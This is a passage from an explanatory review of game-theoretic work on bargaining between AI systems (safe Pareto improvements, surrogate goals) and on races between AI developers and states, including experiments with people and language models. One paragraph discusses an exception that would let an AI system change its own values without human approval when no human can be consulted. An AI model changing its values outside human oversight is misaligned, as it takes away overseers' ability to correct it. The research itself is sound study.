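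In DiGiovanni and colleagues' model, participation independence and the assumptions about beliefs are enough to make agents prefer SPIs. Whether agents also need foreknowledge independence is an open question, and the answer affects when they should adopt surrogate goals. If an agent adopts a surrogate goal before choosing its demands, it already cares about threats against that goal and has a reason to choose its demands carefully. If it chooses its demands first, it may set them high because it expects those threats to be harmless.

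### Better than what?

Oesterheld has also pointed out what he calls a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. In the Demand Game, the agreement makes both countries at least as well off as they would be if their delegates played the original game, but playing that game through delegates is only one alternative to the agreement. Suppose Aliceland believes that Bobbesia will give way if Aliceland publicly binds its delegate to demand the desert with an army. Aliceland then expects a payoff of 2, and the proof doesn't show that it would do better by accepting the SPI.

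DiGiovanni and colleagues' method can add renegotiation to any program a player is considering, even one that never yields, so it does not require a particular default. Aliceland could keep its tough commitment but allow a less destructive outcome if Bobbesia had made a tough commitment too. However, the case for renegotiating depends on Aliceland believing that Bobbesia will not respond by bargaining harder.

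Oesterheld has discussed another solution, in which an agent adopts a surrogate goal before considering any other commitments. The agent then compares having the goal with not having it, while all later bargaining remains open. An agent that has already made a commitment in a commitment race can no longer decide in this order.

### Keeping the incentives real

In the Demand Game, the delegates had to act on payoffs that were not real. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) studies agreements that leave the players' actual incentives intact. The players first commit to act in the real game according to the result of a "token game", and to make any payments that result calls for. They then write down their moves in the token game before playing the real one.

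One example is a version of Chicken in which player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so it never concedes by default. The other outcomes, with player 1's payoff first, are:

| Outcome | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
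| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. To produce the payoffs of 5 and 3, player 1 dares, player 2 concedes, and player 1 transfers 3 of its payoff of 8 to player 2. If both write "dare", a lottery has them both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise.

The token game keeps some chance of a crash because removing it would make daring less risky, and players might then dare more often. In the original game, daring gains a player 2 if the other swerves and loses it 10 if the other dares. In the token game, daring gains the player 1 or loses it 5. The ratio is the same, so players who respond to their real payoffs have no reason to dare more often than before.

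Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments make SPIs possible in more games. Surprisingly, the ability to destroy some of one's own payoff does too. In some games, the only way to help player 1 also raises one of player 2's payoffs, which would change player 2's incentives. Player 2 can keep its incentives the same by committing to destroy the extra gain.

The players can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the result of the token game. With such contracts, SPIs exist in essentially every game except those where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. In randomly generated games, payments, contracts and the destruction of payoffs made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods did. The experiments did not test whether AI systems would accept such agreements or play the token game as the theory assumes.

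### Losing the option by accident

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that early decisions could prevent this. In its 2026 agenda, it plans to study which decisions could do this and to test whether current models recommend them. An AI system might hastily bind its successors to a demand without allowing for renegotiation. Or it might wait too long, if SPIs turn out to be harder to agree on once one side has committed.

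Sensible safety rules could also block surrogate goals. Developers might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot possibly consult a human. According to the agenda, this would add little risk of misalignment, but the system would have to judge correctly that nobody was available and that the new goal was a surrogate.

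## The race to build AI first, and what players do in it

Safe Pareto improvements are meant for AI systems that already exist and must deal with one another, but the developers who build those systems also face a strategic problem. If the first to succeed gains a large advantage, each developer is tempted to skip safety work to save time, even if they would all prefer that everyone took more care.

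*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

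A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to losing.

### When the teams know each other's capabilities

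Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. The runner-up therefore undercuts the leader whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

To stay in front, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

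| Enmity | Leader's safety level | Runner-up's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0% |

Armstrong and colleagues worked out only the leader's safety level. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later gave the runner-up's level, which is 1 − e times the leader's. When the lead is small enough for the runner-up to be a threat, these safety levels make the two scores equal, so the leader cannot take more care without losing to the less careful runner-up.

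The danger in this case depends on the gap in capability between the teams, not on how capable they are. If two teams are equally capable, the only equilibrium is for both to take no precautions, which makes disaster certain. With an enmity of 1, each team then gets 0, whereas each would average 0.5 if both chose complete safety and had an even chance of winning.

### Enmity, the number of teams and information

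Armstrong and colleagues compared this case with two others: private information, where each team knows only its own capability, and no information, where teams don't know even their own. They thought the no-information case was close to the real situation in 2013, because developers knew what resources they had but not how hard it would be to build AI.

With no information, all n teams choose the same safety level s, so each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team's AI is also less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, so s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is lower. With private information, a similar argument shows that a team with capability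 x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Risk falls as μ rises, because giving up all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, and that matters less when capabilities vary widely. Lower enmity also reduces risk in all three cases. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it lowers the risk when information is private and μ is high. This is because only teams with low capability then take risks, and the most capable of five teams is less likely to have low capability than the most capable of two.

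The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Making capabilities public can make the race more dangerous than keeping them private, so that each team knows only its own. With two teams and a μ of 2, the risk rises from 19% to 23%. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, which remains fairly common as μ grows. The winner takes risks under private information only if every team has low capability, which quickly becomes unlikely.

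But publicity reduces the risk when μ is 1, so the model does not support a general rule for secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it private otherwise. They warned that secrecy could make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. They also suggested merging teams, reducing enmity through joint projects, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners gains little.

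In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model and reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

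### When the leader can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck. In their model, two states with scores k₁ and k₂ compete, and the first wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))),

where m measures how decisive a lead is. If m is 0, the winner is random. As m grows without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

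Luck makes the greatest difference when two rivals know they are evenly matched. Suppose enmity is 1 and both choose safety level s. If one rival lowers its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by about mε/4. Winning is worth s, so it gains about msε/4. But it already had a half chance of winning, so the lost safety reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at s = 2/m, so both choose that level, or complete safety if m is 2 or less.

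| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.2 in score wins | Chance of disaster between level rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 50% |
| 10 | 88% | 80% |

Whether public information is more dangerous than private information depends on how much luck matters. In one example, with a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was more dangerous only when m was above about 6. States that know they are level have the strongest reason to cut corners when a small lead is decisive, but they become safer fastest as luck grows more important. Complete ignorance was at least as safe as private information at every value of m.

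A regulator deciding whether to publish developers' progress would therefore need to know how reliably a small lead turns into victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to measure, but suggest that m is low while researchers are still searching for a workable approach and higher once they are improving an existing technology. For example, in 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still openly published important results on fission. By 1942, the estimates were much more precise and the American government was ready to spend heavily.

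Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a race in which secrecy increased the danger. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States quickly built missiles in response. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Public knowledge of the true numbers might have prevented this build-up. But the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 started a race between two close rivals. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they differ in many other ways. In addition, the model is about accidents with a new technology, whereas the main danger of a missile build-up was war.

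In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser also runs risky tests, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know. Overall safety then depends partly on each side's precautions, so each state benefits less from its own care and takes less of it.

A large lead may not make the race safe either. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies when states use a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. In the 2013 model, a wider gap never makes the leader less safe.

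### Developers that copy success

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that teams go straight to an equilibrium. In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019) objected that this leaves out how teams might adapt to each other during a race. They proposed using evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have done well.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race to build AI as a game between two developers. They must complete W rounds of work to win a prize B, and they earn a smaller income in each round. A safe developer pays a small cost and advances at speed 1. An unsafe developer advances at a faster speed, s, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. A regulator may also catch it, and then it earns nothing for that round. A third type of developer starts safe and then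 copies its rival's last move.

In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds, and an unsafe one works 1.5 times as fast. Leaving out the much smaller income from each round, the average payoffs per round when the chance of a setback is 60% are:

| | Column is safe | Column is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Row is safe | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| Row is unsafe | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

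This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An unsafe developer gets 60 against a safe one because it wins 150 per round 40% of the time.

In general, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is about 33% in this example. Safe behaviour spreads through the population if it earns more on average when half the other developers are safe and half are not. This requires p above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between these limits, developers would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Han and colleagues argue that a regulator should demand more safety in this range. Above 78%, safe behaviour spreads by itself, and below 33%, they say, developers are better off taking the risk.

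The claim about low risks depends on how the model values speed. Two unsafe developers share the same prize of 10,000 as two safe ones, so any chance of a setback lowers the total they can expect. Their payoff is higher only because the model divides their winnings by fewer rounds, which treats getting AI sooner as a benefit in itself. The model also measures welfare as the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues found that the limits stay the same if a setback also hurts the other developers in the race, but a government would have to consider people outside the race too.

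When the prize is close, developers that copy their rival's last move do not change the result. This kind of reciprocity can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this race the unsafe rival gains a lead in the first round. Copying the rival from then on only keeps the gap from growing, and the rival still takes the whole prize. With more competitors, it is more likely that at least one of them is unsafe and wins.

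If the prize is very far off, the income from each round matters more than finishing first. Safe developers and those that copy their rivals then usually come to dominate, and the outcome depends most on how often a regulator catches unsafe behaviour. Han and colleagues also find cases in which developers would do better by being less cautious. The right policy in their model therefore depends on how close powerful AI is, and developers and governments may disagree about that.

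### Is the race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

People often describe the race between the United States and China as an arms race that neither side can risk leaving. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes this view, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 claim that hopes for an international safety treaty seem "fanciful". In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) worked out when the description fits.

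In one model of the race, two countries each choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets a smaller amount B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added risk of a catastrophe.

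Accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline increases the chance of being first by 0.5 − x. It is therefore worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), minus c. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25, the extra chance of being first is worth 20. The expected payoffs are:

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c is 10 | Payoffs if c is 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only country 1 accelerates | 70, 30 | 50, 10 |
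| Both accelerate | 50, 50 | 30, 30 |

When the cost c is 10, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both countries accelerate. When c is 30, neither gains by accelerating first, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate still does better to accelerate too, because it will bear the cost either way. This is a coordination game, in which the countries mainly need to convince each other that they will hold back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a shared understanding of the risks would help, but that the countries would also need ways to verify each other's restraint.

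Mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium in this model because one country accelerating is enough to create the full danger, even if the other reaches AGI first. In the 2013 model, only the winner's precautions matter. If that were true here, both countries would incur c only when the winner had accelerated, so a careful country would protect both by winning. With the numbers above, keeping to the baseline would then be the best choice whatever the rival did, as long as c was above 80. The best choice can therefore depend on whether the danger comes mainly from the first AGI or from everything developers do along the way.

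Abraham and colleagues also let the countries invest over many rounds, earning returns from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. In any given round, the probability that it does not arrive is p. Suppose each country has to choose one pace and keep to it. When c is 10, the temptation to accelerate is worth 20 − 10 = 10. With p at 0.9, restraint is stable if two careful countries each earn at least 1.1 more per round than a country that accelerates alone. With p at 0.5, the difference has to be at least 10. As in Han and colleagues' model, restraint is easier when AGI is likely to take longer to arrive, but here that holds only if going slowly earns more in the meantime. If it doesn't, restraint depends on each country threatening to accelerate permanently once the other does, which works only if each can detect the other's acceleration.

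The model assumes that all countries agree about A, B, x and c, but one country might expect to gain more from AGI than another, or consider the risk much smaller. Abraham and colleagues list these possibilities among the model's limitations, and add that a country could gain by following a pioneer. Nobody has reliable values for the four quantities, so the analysis shows what the two sides would have to disagree about but not which game they are playing.

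### People in the race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the evolutionary model. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They could see each other's progress, earlier choices and accumulated risk.

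Players also earned more points immediately by choosing Unsafe. A player earned 2.4 points for choosing Unsafe against Safe, 2 if both chose Unsafe, 1 if both chose Safe, and 0.6 for choosing Safe against Unsafe. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player won 50 if they were tied.

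A winner, or a player who tied, could then lose everything. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds would face a 30% risk if the maximum was 90%.

These rules make it tempting to get slightly ahead even when the maximum risk is high. Against an opponent who chooses Safe in all nine rounds, a player who does the same gets 59 points. A player who instead chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize unless they lose everything. With a maximum risk of 90%, the chance of that loss is 10%, and the average payoff is about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round, each averages only about 7.

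Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. At its main settings, the evolutionary benchmark predicted a large difference, with Unsafe chosen 98% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 2% of the time at 90%. They could bring the benchmark closer to people's behaviour only by assuming that players made many random choices and had only a weak tendency to copy success. They also could not predict who would choose Unsafe from an earlier task in which participants picked one of six gambles.

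They added the 10% condition after seeing the first results, and behaviour in it did differ from behaviour in the other two conditions. Most of their analysis suggests that people took more risks when the maximum was 10%, as one would expect, but one figure's caption gives the opposite direction.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice. But some pairs may have taken more risks throughout. When the researchers allowed for such differences between pairs, the link was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

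The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This was statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048), but not without it (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe, the pattern tended to reverse. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these findings as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

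Even if people who fall behind do take more risks, they may be responding to the game's scoring rules rather than to fear. A loser keeps the points from each round and cannot suffer a setback, so a player who is sure to lose earns 1.4 more points per round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. A real company that falls behind, in contrast, can still cause an accident.

The experiment tests the theory's predictions about how people behave in a particular game. It cannot measure how tempted actual developers are to cut corners, because they face laws, investors and public opinion, don't know the odds of a disaster, and can harm people who never joined the race. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Every participant could also see how the race stood, so the results don't help settle whether public or private information is safer.

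### Language models in the same game

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported on language models playing the same two-player race. It compared 60 sequences of choices from each of seven models with 340 from the earlier human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

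Most of the models also varied much less than people did. A computer program sorted the sequences into eleven groups by the players' choices and relative positions. People's sequences fell into all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three mostly safe groups, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two groups in which both players started with Safe. GPT-5.4-nano was an exception, since about half of its sequences did not fit any group.

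Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the researchers compared hundreds of different people with repeated runs of a single model playing against itself. Together, the seven models covered a wide range of behaviour. The result matters more if many developers in a race take advice from the same model, since they might all make the same choice.

The best predictor of choices also differed between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for people, it was the opponent's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the distance between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk. A model can therefore choose Unsafe about as often as people do on average and still be a poor stand-in for them.

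It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested this in detail on an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected its choices if P meant Safe but not if Q did. Much more capable models such as Claude Opus 5 may not share these weaknesses, but this test does not show whether they do.

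In races with three to five players, adding competitors did not steadily increase or reduce Unsafe choices. The effect of falling behind depended on how the prompt described the company's executive. With no description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, the pattern that Fernández Domingos and Han had proposed for people. When one sentence in the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last.

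## When rival developers would slow down by themselves

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable deal was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) takes these remarks to mean that each firm would slow down only if its rivals did. The 2013 race model cannot show whether that condition could be met, because its teams choose their precautions once and never respond to one another.

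Pacing means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can catch up. Firms might do this without a treaty if each could see what the others were doing and expected them to match its restraint.

### Waiting for safety to catch up

Fudenberg and Koh study this possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using the model of two AI firms described at the start. Capability can be measured in years of full-speed work, so a firm that races gains one year of capability per year and a firm that pauses gains none. A safety threshold, which represents the level of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. The two firms' capabilities and the threshold make up the state of the game.

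The more capable firm sets the frontier. The firms face a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes, only while the frontier is above the safety threshold. The hazard may grow as the frontier moves further above the threshold. A pause does not end the danger at once, because existing models stay above the threshold until it rises to their level.

Each year of a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and each year of its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β. The firms care only about profit, discounted at a rate r.

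Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, the firm that is behind races, while the leader advances to its best distance above the threshold and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. That distance may be zero, in which case the leader moves along the threshold at speed g. Once the firms are level, they wait for safety to catch up if it is not too far behind, then both advance along the threshold without risk.

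A profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium if each firm's speed depends only on the current state and neither firm could gain by changing its plan in any state. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the frontier is above the threshold, the results are:

| Hazard λ | What is in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing; permanent pacing from the threshold is impossible |
| Between the two limits | Both racing and pacing |
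| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing; the racing profile is not |

The lower limit comes from comparing the profit firms lose by both slowing down with the hazard they avoid. When both drop from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth but regains (1 − g)β because its rival has also slowed. If the hazard is smaller than the difference, each firm is better off racing. A firm that races sets the frontier, so whatever its rival does, it faces the same hazard as it would if both raced and earns at least as much. Firms therefore keep racing when the hazard is low, even if they can observe each other perfectly.

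The upper limit applies to a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing. Nothing offsets the leader's lost growth of (1 − g)α, so it slows down only if the hazard is larger than this loss.

The racing profile is no longer an equilibrium above the upper limit because a firm that is ahead could gain by slowing down on its own for a while to reduce the risk. Fudenberg and Koh also consider strategies that depend on everything the firms have done so far. They conclude that a high enough risk still rules out endless racing in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a firm that pauses can rely on its rival's interest in avoiding disaster.

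### A two-year wait

This example adapts one of Fudenberg and Koh's by treating their unit of time as ten years and keeping the hazard constant. A year of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%. Firms discount the future at 30% a year, and safety advances at half of full speed. The two limits are then 5% and 10% a year. Suppose the hazard is 9% a year, the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, and its rival is one year of work behind.

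Under the pacing profile, the leader goes at half speed and the rival at full speed until they are level after two years. The leader's profit stays constant over those years because its own progress adds 10% a year and its rival's takes away 10%. Both firms then go at half speed, and their profits grow by 5% a year with no risk. For the leader, the first two years are worth 1.50 times its current annual profit and the later years are worth 2.20 times, for a total of 3.70. Racing from the start is worth 3.45, so the leader goes at half speed.

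If the rival will keep racing after it catches up, waiting is worth only 3.40, and the leader does better to race immediately. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do two years later. The leader can't learn this by watching the rival, because the rival races during those two years in either case.

If the firms were level but already above the threshold, they would wait only if safety could catch up within about 15 months. Otherwise they would race indefinitely, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by matching it. If safety progresses at nine tenths of full speed, the limits fall to 1% and 2% a year.

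These limits still allow great danger. In the main example, firms would race at a constant hazard of 4% a year, which amounts to about a one in three chance of disaster within ten years. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to everyone else.

### When a rival can hide its progress

AI companies often have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag L between developing a model and deploying it, when it becomes visible and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival can respond. Even if the rival then races too, the first firm keeps that lead and the extra profit until a disaster occurs.

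With the numbers from the example, the longest lag at which pacing can survive is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 4% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 12% | Pacing can survive any lag |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is only slightly above the lower limit. Pacing is then barely better than racing, so a small secret lead is enough to make racing the better choice.

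This version assumes that a model creates no risk before deployment. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a counterexample, because it happened during an evaluation. If internal models are dangerous, secret racing would probably be less attractive than the table implies, because developers would face the danger before they made any profit.

*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can never restart once they stop. Risk comes only from moving the frontier forward, so it ends when both firms stop. If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop no later than the point where the hazard equals the rate at which further progress would raise a firm's profit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

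Such coordination can still come very late. Suppose again that progress raises profit by 20% a year, and that the hazard starts at zero and rises by one percentage point with each year of work. The firms stop after 20 years, when the hazard reaches 20% a year. By then, there is an 86% chance that disaster has struck.

If each firm takes long enough to detect that the other has stopped, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make early stopping harder to sustain, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Still faster detection makes early stopping possible again.

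### A moratorium out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about states. In its model, two countries each decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically important work. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts, while a country that pauses and wins faces no such risk.

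A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and losing control costs both countries C. Let P be a country's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and σ a measure of how uncertain the race is. If its rival pauses, a country does best to pause too when

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − P) − 1.

A similar formula gives the higher cost at which pausing is best even if the rival races. For two equally capable countries, the formulas give these thresholds:

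| Winner's advantage W | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | Pausing is best against a racer if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |

In the first row, a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good (C = 2). A mutual pause is then stable, but so is a mutual race, so the countries need to trust each other to pause. If C were above 8.86, both would pause without any trust. If C is still 2 but one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning, the leader would pause whatever its rival did, and the laggard would race to overtake it.

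Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. They cite expert statements, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows growing concern, but it does not show whether C is above or below a threshold.

The favourable result depends on the model's assumption that if both countries pause, one of them still wins and its superintelligence is certain to be safe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause only gives safety research time to catch up, and the firms may decide that the wait isn't worthwhile. If a real moratorium delayed superintelligence without making it safe, pausing would be worth less than these formulas imply.

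### A race that a larger disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Two players are close to being able to deploy AGI. Deployment costs I, the AGI is safe with probability q, and a safe AGI is worth V to whoever deploys it first. An unsafe one costs each player D. In the winner-takes-all case, the payoffs are

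qV − (1 − q)D − I for the player who deploys, and −(1 − q)D for the other.

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player or its rival deploys first, so it cancels when the player compares the two options. Deploying first is therefore better whenever V is above I/q, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above (I + (1 − q)D)/q. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

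Tan gives no calibrated values, but as an illustration, suppose I is 10, q is 80% and D is 100. A player then prefers deploying first to letting the rival deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deploying has a positive payoff only when V exceeds 37.5. At a V of 30, the player deploys because deploying is worth −6 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20.

If nobody deployed, both players would get 0, which is better than either. Tan leaves this option out because he treats the rival's acceleration as a given once the race is under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader may hold back because its rival will respond by holding back later. The two models differ on what happens after one side waits. Tan's result fits cases where the rival is certain to deploy at once and just as dangerously.

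A player has more reason to race if it believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, it will deploy first for any positive V in this example. A larger D now strengthens the motive to race, because the player thinks that deploying first protects everyone from a less careful rival. Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, and might speed it up.

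Tan suggests changing the payoffs instead. For players to wait until deployment benefits the two of them jointly, V would have to reach 62.5 in the example. A regulator could achieve this by imposing a private penalty of 2D, or 200, on the first to deploy if its AGI proved unsafe, or an agreement could give the loser 40% of the prize. Tan acknowledges that no company or state could post collateral worth twice the damage from a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller penalties would still help.

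### Splitting the pressure to race

Gan asks how much of the pressure to race comes from competition for the prize and how much from others sharing the risk. In his model, labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. They are racing through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Delay gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

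In equilibrium, a lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the industry's cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)v.

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ is how much each month of head start improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and v is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the hurdle is only r, because no lab loses its place in the race by delaying.

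Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 0.075 and a v of 0.5. The hurdle is then about 8.3% a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. Discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this. Another 0.5 points come from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and the contest for the prize adds 7.5 points.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
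|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

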